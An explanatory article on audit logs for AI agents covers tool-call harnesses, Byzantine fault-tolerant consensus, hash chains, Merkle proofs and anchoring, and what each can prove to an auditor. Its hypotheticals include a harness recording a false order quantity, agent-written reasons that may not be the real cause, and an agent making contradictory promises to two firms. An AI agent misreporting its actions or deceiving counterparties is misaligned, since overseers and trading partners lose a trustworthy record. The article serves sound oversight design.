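# Blockchain-anchored audit logs for AI agents: what Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus does and does not guarantee about agent actions

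## How an agent's action becomes an entry in a shared log

An audit log is a record of what a system has done, kept so that others can check it later. AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose actions and then carry them out. Companies now let them place orders, move money and change databases. Several research groups have proposed audit logs for these agents that no single company controls. In some designs, several organisations each hold a copy of the log, and their computers vote on every addition under a Byzantine fault-tolerant consensus protocol, which keeps the properly working computers in agreement even when a limited number of the others send false messages. In other designs, one organisation keeps the log and publishes a short fingerprint of it on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share and nobody can rewrite unnoticed. Publishing the fingerprint this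 way is called anchoring.

### Agents, harnesses and tool calls

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot send an order or delete a file itself. A developer writes a program around the model and tells the model which operations, called tools, it can request and what inputs each one takes. When the model's output contains such a request, known as a tool call, the program runs the tool. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Claude's maker, Anthropic, states that the model "never runs anything on its own".

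The exchange usually runs as a loop, which starts when the program sends the model a user's message and the list of tools. The model replies with the name of a tool and its arguments as structured data, for instance an ordering tool with a quantity of 500. The program runs the operation and sends back the result with the conversation so far, and the model replies again, perhaps with another call. The loop ends when a reply contains no call. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes the same sequence, with the code running on the developer's side. For web search and a few other tools, however, Anthropic runs the code on its own servers and sends the developer's program an account of what ran. Whoever executed an action is therefore in the best position to record it first-hand, and that is not always the firm that the agent belongs to.

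The harness is the program around the model. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the system that processes inputs, orchestrates tool calls and returns results, and it treats an agent as the harness and the model working together. So when an agent orders the wrong quantity, the mistake may be in the model's text or in the harness code that acted on it.

The harness usually also records what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) audited sixteen agent frameworks and found that the harness was the only writer of the record in every one. An auditor who arrives later has little evidence beyond that record.

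A record of a run also differs from the state of the world after it. Anthropic's guide to evals gives the example of a flight-booking agent that says at the end of its transcript that it has booked the flight. The agent has booked it only if a reservation exists in the airline's database.

### Agents that delegate to other firms

An agent can also hand work to someone else's agent. The main open standard for this is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and which reached its first stable version in March 2026. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), and companies already use it in supply chains and financial services. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* explains that A2A covers traffic between organisations, while a companion standard, the Model Context Protocol,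 connects an agent to internal tools and data.

*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) reduces the standard to four objects. An agent's owner publishes an agent card, a file that lists what the agent can do, where to reach it and how to authenticate. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as working, completed or rejected. Messages pass between the two agents, and an artifact is whatever the task produced.

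The firm that delegates a task sees only these four objects, not the other agent's tools, memory, model or plan. Each firm can therefore log what crossed the boundary and what happened on its own side, but it depends on the other firm's account for the rest.

### Hashes, signatures, replicated logs and blockchains

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of nearly any size into a short string called a digest. The same file always yields the same digest, and changing one bit of the file yields a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte digests. Different files with the same SHA-256 digest must exist, but finding a pair would take about $2^{128}$ attempts. In *Blockchain Technology Overview*, a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Yaga, Mell and colleagues (2018) calculated that the whole Bitcoin network at its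 2015 speed would need some 36 trillion years to find one. Anyone who kept a file's digest can therefore check later that the file is unchanged, without trusting whoever stored it, but the check doesn't show whether the file's contents are true.

A signer creates a digital signature with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, a valid signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence, which makes it hard for the signer to deny having signed. Chen, Moody and colleagues (2023) call this non-repudiation in *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*.

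A signature identifies only a key. Yaga and colleagues note that a blockchain's signature check links a transaction to the owner of a private key but cannot link that owner to a real-world identity. Agents add a further gap, because a model only emits text and the harness or some other program at the firm has to do the signing. "Signed by A's agent" therefore means that software with access to A's key signed the entry.

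A replicated log is a list of entries that several computers, here called ledger nodes, each store in full and in the same order. Because no copy is the master, the nodes need a procedure, called a consensus protocol, for agreeing on which entry comes next.

A blockchain is a replicated log that groups its entries into blocks and stores the hash of each block in the next one. If someone alters an old block, its hash no longer matches the one stored in the next block. Anyone may add blocks to a permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin, while only approved members may add them to a permissioned one.

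Anchoring takes up very little space on the chain. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built and tested a system, described in *Agent Flight Recorder*, in which the agent's operator periodically publishes a 32-byte digest covering a batch of entries, plus a pointer to the previous digest. The entries stay off the chain.

### One order, from text to entry

Suppose firm A buys parts from firm B, and firm C delivers them. Each firm uses an agent for routine work. The three firms and an outside auditor, D, each run one ledger node, and the four nodes keep a shared log of what the agents do. A manager at A tells A's agent to order 50 units.

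1. A's model emits text. The text contains a call to the ordering tool with a quantity of 500. Perhaps the model misread the request, or picked up a pack size from B's catalogue.
2. A's harness dispatches the call. It sends B's agent a message that asks for 500 units.
3. Something changes in the world. B's agent accepts the order, B's stock system sets aside 500 units, and C's agent arranges their delivery.
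4. A recorder writes an entry. The recorder in this case is A's harness, and the entry reads "ordered 50". The harness signs it with A's key and submits it to the log. It may have copied the figure from the manager's request when it should have taken it from the call. Or somebody at A may have set it up to write whatever looks best.
5. The ledger nodes order the entry. They exchange signed votes, settle on position 812, and each store the same entry there.
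6. An auditor reads it. Weeks later A refuses to pay for 450 units that nobody at A asked for, B insists that the order was for 500, and D opens the log. At position 812 D finds "ordered 50" with a valid signature from A.

The entry is false even though it passes every cryptographic check. The error was already in the entry when it reached the nodes, and the nodes did nothing wrong. B's node could in principle have compared the entry with B's own order book, but nodes typically check only that an entry has the right form and a valid signature.

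Bindschaedler and colleagues define an agent action as any discrete step in a run, such as a tool call, an approval decision, a delegation request or a change in an outside system. Their recorder stores each action under eight headings. Three of these are the intent (the call the model proposed), the execution (the command that ran, with its exact parameters) and the effects (what came back or what changed). The other five cover the policy checks, any human approval, the sources the agent had consulted, the version of the code, and who delegated the task to whom.

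An honest recorder of this kind would have put 500 under all three of the first headings, and D could have seen immediately that 50 became 500 in the model's own output. The single line "Ordered 50" doesn't show this. But the headings help only if they are filled in correctly, and a harness that wrongly records 50 on a single line could also record 50 under all three headings.

The same difficulty arises with any ledger that records events outside itself. Yaga and colleagues give the example of a customer who pays for goods in cryptocurrency. Nothing within the blockchain network can determine whether the goods were shipped, so a sensor or a person has to report it. They add that digital systems in general have this problem, which seems right, since A's private database would have held the same wrong number.

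### Why the firms want a shared log at all

The firms have a reason to use a shared log, even though it can hold a false entry just as a private one can: its entries are harder to change after a dispute begins. With private logs, A and B could each edit their own record once they knew which number would help them. D would then face two conflicting records, each held by a party with money at stake. *BlockA2A* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a proposal to put a blockchain underneath A2A, similarly argues that people can tamper with centralised logs and that logs from different organisations in one workflow are inconsistent with each other.

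Bindschaedler and colleagues describe a similar case, in which one organisation's agent delegates a task to another's and harm follows. The two organisations disagree about whether anyone authorised the action, and neither one's infrastructure is neutral. If all the organisations hold the log, no single organisation can edit it later, so A cannot change "ordered 50", whether that entry helps or hurts it.

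Permissioned blockchains suit this situation fairly well. Yaga and colleagues describe them as an option for organisations that want to work together but may not fully trust one another, and note that an auditor who joins as a member can follow the records continuously instead of waiting for a periodic audit.

A and B could have gotten some of the same benefit by agreeing beforehand on a third party and sending it their digests for safekeeping. Bindschaedler and colleagues concede that this may be cheaper and simpler than using a public chain. In their analysis, a public chain becomes worthwhile when the parties never agreed on an intermediary.

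Some researchers promise much more from their designs than protection against later edits. Zou and colleagues' design anchors agents' identities, task inputs and outputs, and changes in each task's state to a blockchain. They state in their abstract that the framework ensures "execution integrity" and guarantees accountability across agent interactions. Accountability for the 450 surplus units would require D to know what A's agent actually ordered.

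### The claims a log might support

The statement "the log can be trusted" combines several claims. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) similarly divides an auditor's task in general into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence can be trusted. Any one of these can go unanswered even when the others are answered. In one of the paper's examples, agent A hands a task to agent B, which uses a third party's add-on to call an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The log records B's call but not A's part in it, so the auditor can see who executed the call but not who initiated it.

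For a shared log, the question about evidence needs a finer division, because several different claims hide in it:

- Agreement: no two correct ledger nodes hold different entries at the same position. If the nodes of A, B, C and D all follow the protocol, they have the same text at position 812.
- Integrity: since the nodes committed the entries, nobody has changed, removed or reordered them.
- Completeness: every action within the log's stated scope has an entry. If A's agent had placed a second order with B and the harness had written nothing, this claim would be false even if every existing entry were correct. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an explicit non-goal of their recorder.
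- Accuracy: what an entry says happened did happen. "Ordered 50" fails here.
- Authorship: the model that the log names computed the logged output from the logged input. A might name an expensive model in the log and run a cheap one.
- Genuine reasons: where the log includes the agent's explanation for an action, the explanation gives the real cause. Suppose A's agent had added "stock is low, so ordering extra". That sentence is narration, the agent's own statement about what it did or why, and the model could have produced it whatever had led to the figure of 500. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log altogether, partly because its form varies between providers and partly because some providers may forbid customers to record it.

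In the example, agreement and integrity hold at position 812 but accuracy does not, so the first two do not by themselves imply accuracy. It is less clear how much additional evidence could help. The nodes might be able to check more before they vote, B's copy of the order might count as evidence against A's, or a cryptographic proof might tie an output to a particular model. For each claim on the list, we therefore need to determine whether Byzantine fault-tolerant replication or a blockchain anchor establishes it and, if not, what further evidence would.

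## Agreement and order: what Byzantine fault-tolerant replication proves

The four ledger nodes run a consensus protocol to get agreement, total order and liveness. Agreement means that correct nodes never have different entries at the same position. Total order means that correct nodes' copies all follow one sequence, so if D's copy is shorter than B's, it is the beginning of B's. This follows from agreement, provided that every node fills its positions in turn and leaves no gaps. Liveness means that a submitted entry eventually gets a position in every correct node's copy. Researchers call agreement and total order safety properties. A useful protocol also needs liveness, because a log that never accepted any entries would still be safe.

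A correct node is one that follows the protocol. A Byzantine node may do anything, including crashing, staying silent, sending one vote to B and a different one to D, or coordinating with other Byzantine nodes. Every protocol tolerates up to some number f of Byzantine nodes, and its guarantees no longer hold if there are more than f.

### State machine replication

The usual way to build such a log is state machine replication, which *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (Schneider, 1990) set out as a general method. A state machine is a program with stored state and a set of commands. Its outputs depend only on the sequence of commands it receives, not on the time or other activity in the system. If all correct nodes start in the same state, run the same deterministic program and receive the same commands in the same order, they end in the same state. For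 the firms' log, the state is the list of entries, and the main command appends an entry. If the nodes also kept a running total of units on order, every correct node would have the same total after position 812.

Determinism restricts what a replicated program can do. If each node stamped entries with the time on its own clock, the copies would differ. To avoid this, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999), one node proposes the value and the others adopt it. Schneider gives the example of a program that repeatedly reads a sensor and adjusts an actuator. The reading loop can't be part of the state machine, because its results would depend on when it ran. Instead, a client of the state machine has to read the sensor and submit the reading as a command.

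In the firms' log, A's harness is the client, and it observes what the agent did. The nodes receive only the text the harness submits, so the method does not replicate the observation.

### Why three nodes cannot tolerate one liar

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) showed in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that, without signatures, it takes at least 3f + 1 processors to tolerate f faulty ones that may send inconsistent information to the others. Three processors therefore can't tolerate one such fault, though engineers had generally assumed that the two working processors would outvote the faulty one.

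Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, retold the result as a story about a commanding general who sends an order to his lieutenants. They required two things:

- All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, and one of the three is a traitor. Lieutenant 1, who is loyal, receives "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 sees the same messages in both cases. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal, and the second requirement obliges Lieutenant 1 to attack. He can't tell the cases apart, so he must also attack when the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must retreat in that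 case, because he is loyal and received "retreat". The two loyal lieutenants then act differently, which violates the first requirement.

The result extends to larger groups. If some method let 3f generals cope with f traitors, three generals could each simulate f of them and so cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

Ledger nodes sign their messages. If the commander also signs his orders, the lieutenants can compare what they received and see that he signed both "attack" and "retreat". Lamport and colleagues prove that three generals are then enough. But their solution also assumes that a lieutenant can detect a missing message, which is hard on the internet, where the message may just be late. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) proved that when messages can be late for an unknown length of time, tolerating f Byzantine nodes takes 3f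 + 1 nodes even with signatures, so the firms need the auditor's node as a fourth.

### Overlapping quorums

A short counting argument explains why 3f + 1 nodes are enough for agreement. Suppose an entry becomes final only when a quorum of q nodes out of n has signed votes for it. Take any two quorums, and let s be the size of their overlap, the number of nodes that belong to both. Together the two quorums contain 2q − s different nodes, which can't be more than n. Therefore

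$$s \ge 2q - n.$$

A correct node votes for at most one entry at a given position in a given round of voting. If two conflicting entries both had a quorum, every node in the overlap would have voted for both, so every node in the overlap would be Byzantine. At most f nodes are Byzantine. Conflicting entries are therefore impossible whenever $2q - n > f$.

Liveness sets an upper limit on quorum size. Up to f nodes may never answer, so the rest must be able to form a quorum, which means $q \le n - f$. Putting the largest allowed quorum into the first condition gives $2(n - f) - n > f$, or $n > 3f$. With $n = 3f + 1$ nodes and $q = 2f + 1$, any two quorums share at least f + 1 nodes, one more than the number that may be Byzantine.

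For the firms, n = 4, f = 1 and q = 3, so any two quorums share at least two nodes. Suppose A's node is Byzantine. It sends C and D a vote for "ordered 50" at position 812, and sends B a vote for "ordered 500" at the same position. The first entry can collect votes from A, C and D and become final. The second has votes only from A and B, one short of a quorum, and can't get a third unless C or D votes for both entries.

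If C's node is removed and two votes out of three are enough, two quorums may have only A's node in common. A can then send D a vote for "ordered 50" and B a vote for "ordered 500". D and B each add their own vote and treat their entry as final, so the log splits even though neither did anything wrong. Requiring all three votes would prevent this, but then any one of the three could halt the log by switching off its node.

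With a fifth node, the quorum would have to rise to four, and the log would still tolerate only one Byzantine node. Tolerating two takes seven nodes. Castro and Liskov remark that nodes beyond 3f + 1 slow the system down without making it more resilient.

The argument takes the bound f as given, and nothing in the mathematics makes it true. Castro and Liskov assume that nodes fail independently. To make that plausible against an attacker, they say, each node should run a different implementation of the software and a different operating system, under its own administrator and root password. The four firms have separate administrators. If they all install the same ledger software, though, one bug could make all four nodes Byzantine on the same day. (The same worry returns in another form when language models do the voting.)

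### How four nodes commit one entry

Castro and Liskov published the Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT) protocol in 1999. They used it to build a replicated file system that ran only 3% slower than a standard unreplicated one. In PBFT, one node, the primary, proposes the order of entries, and the other nodes are backups. A view is the period under one primary, and the role passes to another node when the view changes. Say the log is in view 2 and C's node is the primary.

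1. Request. A's harness signs the entry "ordered 50" and sends it to C's node.
2. Pre-prepare. C's node gives the entry position 812. It sends the other three nodes a signed message with the view number, the position and the entry's digest, and attaches the entry.
3. Prepare. Each backup checks the signatures and the digest. It also checks that it is in view 2 and has not accepted a different digest for position 812 in this view. If everything is in order, it sends a signed prepare message to the other nodes. A node treats the entry as prepared once it holds C's proposal and matching prepare messages from two backups (2f in general).
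4. Commit. Each node that has prepared the entry sends the others a signed commit message. When a node holds three matching commit messages (2f + 1), which may include its own, the entry is final for that node. It appends the entry once it has dealt with all the lower positions.
5. Reply. Each node sends A's harness a signed reply, and the harness waits for two that match (f + 1).

A prepared entry has the support of three nodes, the primary and two backups. These three nodes form a quorum, so no other entry can become prepared at position 812 in view 2.

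The commit step keeps a new primary from reassigning the position of an entry that some node has already appended. Suppose B's node appended the entry as soon as it was prepared, and C's node then crashed before A's and D's nodes had received enough prepare messages. A new primary might have no record of the entry and assign position 812 to a different one. With the commit step, no correct node treats an entry as final until at least f + 1 correct nodes hold the evidence that it was prepared.

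That evidence survives a change of primary. If C's node stops responding or ignores A's entry, the harness sends the entry to all the nodes. The backups' timers run out and they request view 3, in which D's node is the primary. Each request lists the entries its sender has prepared, and the new view needs requests from three nodes. If any node committed the entry at position 812, at least two correct nodes had prepared it. Because there are only four nodes, at least one of those two must be among the three that sent requests, and its request brings "ordered 50" into the new view. D's node must then propose that entry again at position 812. The other nodes repeat its calculation and reject the proposal if the result differs.

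None of these checks compares 50 with the 500 in the agent's tool call. Under a rule known as external validity, a log's designers can add a test of an entry's content, but every node must be able to compute that test.

### What HotStuff and Tendermint change

Changing the primary is the communication-heavy and error-prone part of PBFT. *HotStuff* (Yin, Malkhi and colleagues, 2018) counts the signatures and similar codes that nodes receive while a new primary takes over. This count grows with the cube of the number of nodes in PBFT, but only in proportion to the number of nodes in HotStuff. Nodes in HotStuff send their votes to the leader (its name for the primary), which combines 2f + 1 of them into one compact proof called a quorum certificate. HotStuff also adds a round of voting, which lets a new leader continue from the most recent certificate it has without proving to everyone that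 this is safe. The saving hardly matters with four nodes, but Yin and colleagues ran the protocol with over a hundred.

Tendermint was designed for blockchains with many members. *The latest gossip on BFT consensus* (Buchman, Kwon and Milosevic, 2018) has nodes pass messages from neighbour to neighbour and introduces a new mechanism to ensure that the protocol reaches a decision. According to *Blockchain Consensus Protocols in the Wild* (2017), the largest departure from PBFT is that the leader changes after every block. Yin and colleagues point out that at certain steps Tendermint has to wait as long as the slowest expected message could take, while PBFT and HotStuff can move on as soon as enough messages arrive. CometBFT succeeded the original Tendermint software in 2023 (*SoK*, 2026).

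Both protocols still require that fewer than one third of the nodes be Byzantine, and for an auditor's purposes they give the same guarantee as PBFT, provided that their rules are right. Getting the rules right is harder than the counting argument suggests. Fast Tendermint is a variant that saves a round of voting but needs at least 5f + 1 nodes. *Revisiting Fast Tendermint* (Ranchal-Pedrosa, 2026) showed that under the variant's first published specification, a single Byzantine node could make correct nodes reach different decisions. This was possible because a node could jump ahead to a later round without recording the evidence that an earlier round might already have reached a decision. The designers had a formal model, but it restricted such jumps and the published pseudocode didn't, so a safety result for the model did not cover the pseudocode. They repaired the specification in October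 2026, and Ranchal-Pedrosa knows of no system that ran the faulty version. Yin and colleagues mention an earlier case in which researchers found a safety violation in Zyzzyva, a well-known relative of PBFT, only after other systems had adopted it.

### Why liveness depends on timing

PBFT's safety doesn't depend on how fast messages travel, but its liveness does, and no deterministic design could remove this dependence entirely. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that when messages can take arbitrarily long, no deterministic protocol can guarantee a decision if even one node might crash. This holds even if no node lies.

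Agreement is difficult because nodes cannot tell a dead node from a slow one. A situation is open if the system could still reach either of two decisions. Fischer and colleagues first show that at least one starting situation is open. Otherwise, two starting situations that differ only in one node's input would lead to different decisions. But if that node stayed silent, the others would behave identically in both situations and reach the same decision. They then show that from any open situation, messages can be delayed in a way that leads to another open one. Repeating this forever gives a run in which every message eventually arrives but no node ever decides.

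Dwork and colleagues found a realistic way around this, which later protocol designers adopted. They assume that from some moment on, messages arrive within a fixed time, though the nodes don't know when that moment comes. A protocol must never violate agreement, however unreliable the network is, but it only has to reach decisions after that moment. PBFT follows this pattern. When one change of view fails, the nodes wait twice as long before trying the next, so the wait eventually exceeds the real delay. In the journal version of the PBFT paper, Castro and Liskov (2002) state that clients may get no replies during a denial-of-service attack, but they never get bad ones.

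If B's and C's nodes lose their connections for an afternoon, A's and D's nodes can't form a quorum of three, so the log stops. It resumes when B's or C's node reconnects, and no copy holds a wrong entry in the meantime. An auditor who sees no entries for that afternoon can't conclude that the agents were idle.

Bitcoin and other proof-of-work blockchains let anyone join, so they have no fixed n and no quorum to count. Participants compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a great deal of computation, and everyone follows the chain with the most work behind it. When two participants publish rival blocks at about the same time, part of the network builds on each until one branch pulls ahead and the rest switch to it. This switch, called a chain reorganisation, can remove a block that some nodes had already accepted. Each block added on top makes removal less likely but never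 impossible, which is why Yin and colleagues describe Bitcoin as having "only probabilistic safety guarantee and no finality". *Flow* (2020), a design for a blockchain that runs HotStuff, notes that the protocol does not have such reorganisations. Position 812 on the firms' log is therefore final once a quorum commits it, but keeping that guarantee means the log sometimes stops.

### What an auditor has to collect

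The agreement guarantee covers only correct nodes, and an outsider doesn't know which nodes are correct. If a judge asks only A's node for the entry at position 812, the answer doesn't prove what the correct nodes recorded there, because A's node may be Byzantine and could return any text.

The judge needs matching answers from only f + 1 different nodes, because at most f of them can come from Byzantine nodes. Schneider, Castro and Liskov, and Yin and colleagues all have clients wait for f + 1 matching replies. With four nodes and f = 1, the judge needs two.

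A set of 2f + 1 signed commit votes for the same entry serves the same purpose, with the advantage that the judge can check the three signatures years later, even if some of the nodes no longer exist. Anyone can supply the file, including A.

Unlike the judge, D runs a node, so it can rely on its own copy. Schneider observes that a client on the same machine as a node can rely on that node's answer alone. If the machine is faulty, the client is faulty too, and replies from other nodes would not help it. Anyone else still needs more than D's answer.

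Replies that an entry is missing are weaker evidence. If two nodes report that they have nothing at position 900, at least one of them is correct, but a correct node can be behind the others, so the entry may already be final on other nodes.

### When more than f nodes are Byzantine

Suppose A's and C's nodes are both Byzantine, one more faulty node than the log can tolerate. They vote with D's node for "ordered 50" and with B's node for "ordered 500". Each entry gets three votes, so D's node finalizes the first and B's node finalizes the second. The two correct nodes now hold different histories, and each can produce a valid set of signatures for its version.

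The overlap between the quorums did not prevent the split, but it helps to explain it. Any two quorums share at least f + 1 nodes, here A's and C's, and both nodes signed both entries in the same round of voting. Anyone with both sets of signatures can prove that A's and C's keys were used to break the protocol.

Real attacks can be less blatant. In PBFT a node may vote for one entry, and then, when the primary changes, leave that entry out of its report to the new primary. It never signs two votes in the same view. To expose it, an investigator has to compare its earlier vote with its later report. Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, worked out for several protocols when such a comparison is possible. They measured three things: how many Byzantine nodes there may be before the method breaks down, how many correct nodes must hand over the messages they received,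 and how many culprits the resulting proof names. Their results for n = 3f + 1 depend heavily on small details of the design:

| Protocol variant | Byzantine nodes allowed | Correct nodes that must cooperate | Culprits proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBFT, every message signed | up to 2f | 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, "view" variant | up to 2f | 1 | f + 1 |
| HotStuff, "hash" variant | up to 2f | f + 1 | f + 1 |
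| HotStuff, "null" variant | f + 1 | even 2f | 1 |
| PBFT with message authentication codes | f + 1 | even 2f | 0 |
| Algorand | f + 1 | even 2f | 0 |

The last three rows show what is achievable even in the investigator's most favourable case, where only f + 1 nodes are Byzantine and every correct node cooperates. All six variants are equally safe while at most f nodes are Byzantine, so a firm comparing them on security and speed would not notice the difference.

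In normal operation, PBFT authenticates messages with message authentication codes, which are short check values that sender and receiver compute with a shared key. A code convinces the receiver but nobody else, because the receiver could have produced it too. Castro and Liskov used these codes because signatures were slow, and this optimisation made the protocol practical, but it leaves an audit log without evidence that would prove to a third party who sent a message. Combined signatures can cause a similar loss, since some kinds show only that enough nodes signed. Sheng and colleagues assume a kind that also lists the signers. The firms should therefore choose a protocol variant that supports forensics and have every node keep the messages it receives.

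None of these protocols gives the guarantee when more than 2f nodes are Byzantine, such as three out of four. Protocols that need only 2f + 1 nodes, on networks with known delays, never let anyone prove more than one culprit. The method also catches only nodes that voted inconsistently. If A's node votes once, for "ordered 50", and never contradicts that vote, an investigator will find no fault in its conduct as a ledger node.

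### Agents that tell two peers different things

An AI agent can equivocate, which means telling different parties different things about the same matter, as the treacherous commander does in Lamport and colleagues' story. Suppose A is short of cash. Its agent tells B's agent, "We will pay you first, before C," and tells C's agent, "We will pay you first, before B." Each promise is believable by itself. B and C would notice the contradiction only if they compared messages, which competitors or mere acquaintances often don't do.

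If A's agent must post its messages to the shared log, and B's and C's agents act only on messages they find there, A can no longer use this trick unnoticed. The two promises might land at positions 820 and 821, and both firms read both of them. A also can't show B one text at position 820 and C another, because agreement rules that out as long as at most one node is Byzantine. This protection, which a private log at A would not give B and C, looks like the strongest reason to use consensus in designs that connect agents from different firms.

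For this to work in practice, B and C must ignore promises made outside the log, because A's agent can also send private messages. They must also be able to read each other's entries. If the log holds only digests or encrypted text, B and C see two strings they can't interpret. But firms may be reluctant to show their payment terms to every member, and Castro and Liskov warn that their protocol does not stop a faulty node from leaking what it stores.

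A's agent could instead sign every message, and B and C could forward what they receive to each other, as in the story of the generals. This takes fewer resources than a log, and two contradictory signed promises are equally strong evidence against A either way, but with a log the comparison happens by default.

Neither method stops A's agent from telling every firm the same lie. For example, it can post "We pay all suppliers within ten days" at position 822 when that is false.

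### The guarantee written out

Let $H$ be the set of correct ledger nodes, and let $L_i[k]$ be the entry that node $i$ has committed at position $k$. If $n \ge 3f + 1$ and at most f nodes are Byzantine, then

$$\forall i, j \in H \;\; \forall k: \quad \text{if } L_i[k] \text{ and } L_j[k] \text{ both exist, then } L_i[k] = L_j[k].$$

The quantifiers range over nodes and positions, and the equation compares one entry with another. No symbol stands for a purchase order, a delivery or a model's output, so the statement would remain true if "ordered 50" were replaced in every copy with "ordered 500" or with unrelated text.

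The argument about Lieutenant 1 also shows this. If A's agent orders 50 units in one scenario and 500 in another, and the harness submits "ordered 50" in both, the nodes receive identical messages. They run the same deterministic program, so they can end up with identical logs. Someone who reads only the log cannot tell whether the agent ordered 50 units or 500, and adding honest nodes would not change that.

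These protocols don't guarantee that a client's input is correct. Castro and Liskov note that a faulty client can write garbage data to a shared file, and that all correct clients will then see the same garbage. Schneider warns that a fault-tolerant state machine isn't enough to make a whole system fault-tolerant, because faulty clients can still send it bad requests. Lamport and colleagues write that when an input device is faulty, such as a radar that reports meaningless values, a solution to the generals' problem can only guarantee that all processors use the same value, so an important input should come from several separate devices. At position 812, the only input was "ordered 50", which came from A's harness, and all four nodes correctly agreed on it.

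## Integrity: what hash chains and blockchain anchoring prove

All four firms' nodes hold "ordered 50" at position 812. Replication also protects the log's integrity as long as at most f nodes are Byzantine, because correct nodes never overwrite a final entry. That doesn't help if an outsider suspects all four firms of rewriting their copies together, or if a single firm keeps the log. Hash chains and anchoring can cover both cases.

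### From a hash chain to a published root

In a hash chain, every entry contains the digest of the entry before it. If $H$ is the hash function and $e_i$ is the entry at position i, then

$$e_i.\mathrm{prev} = H(e_{i-1}).$$

If someone at A changes position 812 to "ordered 500", the digest stored at 813 no longer matches. They can correct 813, but this changes 813's digest, so they must also correct 814, and so on to the end of the log. A computer can do this quickly. The chain therefore reveals the change only if somebody else has kept a later digest. If D has a copy of the digest of entry 900, D can detect any change A makes up to position 900.

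To check position 812 this way, D would have to recompute every digest from 812 to 900. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle invented in the late 1970s, makes the check much shorter. Take the eight entries at positions 809 to 816, and call their digests $h_1$ to $h_8$, so that $h_4$ belongs to position 812. The keeper of the log hashes the digests in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until only one digest is left (the sign $\|$ joins two strings):

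$$
\begin{aligned}
&h_{12} = H(h_1 \| h_2), \quad h_{34} = H(h_3 \| h_4), \quad h_{56} = H(h_5 \| h_6), \quad h_{78} = H(h_7 \| h_8)\\
&h_{1234} = H(h_{12} \| h_{34}), \quad h_{5678} = H(h_{56} \| h_{78})\\
&M = H(h_{1234} \| h_{5678})
\end{aligned}
$$

The last digest, $M$, is the root. To prove that "ordered 50" is in the tree, the keeper gives D the entry and three hashes: $h_3$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{5678}$. D hashes the entry to get $h_4$, combines it with $h_3$ to get $h_{34}$, combines that with $h_{12}$ to get $h_{1234}$, and combines that with $h_{5678}$ to get $M$. If the result equals the root that D already had, the entry was in the tree. The three hashes are called an inclusion proof and take up 96 bytes. Doubling the number of entries adds only one hash, so the proof for a tree of a million entries needs 20.

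A can't produce a valid proof for "ordered 500" against the same root. D's calculation would start from a different text but still have to end at $M$, so at some step two different inputs would have to give the same output. Nobody knows how to find such a collision in SHA-256.

The remaining step is to publish the root. Until then, A can swap an entry, rebuild the tree and present the new root as the original. Once the root is published where A can't alter it, A is committed to those eight entries. Publishing a new root at regular intervals extends this commitment to the whole log.

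These ideas are older than blockchains. In 1991, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed that a timestamping service link each certificate to earlier ones, so that even the service couldn't backdate a document. In 1999, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey designed logs for computers that an intruder might take over. Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach (2009) used hash trees to make tampering by an untrusted log server detectable. In a log of 80 million events, their prototype needed a 3-kilobyte path to prove that an event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Certificate Transparency, which Google engineers specified in 2013, applies such trees to the certificates that identify websites, so that a site's owner can discover certificates that somebody else obtained for the site.

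### Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler and colleagues combined these parts into a recorder for agents and measured what each part contributes. Of the recorder's eight fields, the approval field holds the approver's identity, the text the approver saw and the time. The context field holds digests of the documents the agent retrieved and records whether the action ran in a test environment or in production. The delegation field includes the digest of the parent event in the other agent's log, so an investigator could trace an order from one agent's log to the other's.

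The recorder first writes each event in a fixed binary format, because the same data with its fields in another order would have a different digest. It stores the event's full content, called the payload, separately from a short record that contains the payload's digest. The hash chain and the tree cover only the records. An operator can encrypt each payload with a separate key and give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. This protects the other events only while the audit is cooperative, because anyone who obtains the key for a whole batch can derive the key to every payload in it.

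A batch is called an epoch. When epoch $t$ closes, the recorder computes its Merkle root $M_t$ and links it to the previous epoch:

$$R_t = H(M_t \,\|\, R_{t-1}).$$

Only $R_t$ and a pointer to the previous root go on the blockchain. If an operator later drops a whole epoch, the next epoch's pointer matches none of the remaining roots.

The team generated artificial test logs of up to 10,000 events across eight kinds of tool call. They started with plain logging and added one layer at a time. They then tampered with a 10,000-event log at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. In a fork attack, a second recorder writes an alternative history that branches off the original.

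| Attack | Caught by hash chain | With Merkle batches added | With anchoring added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Delete an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reorder entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

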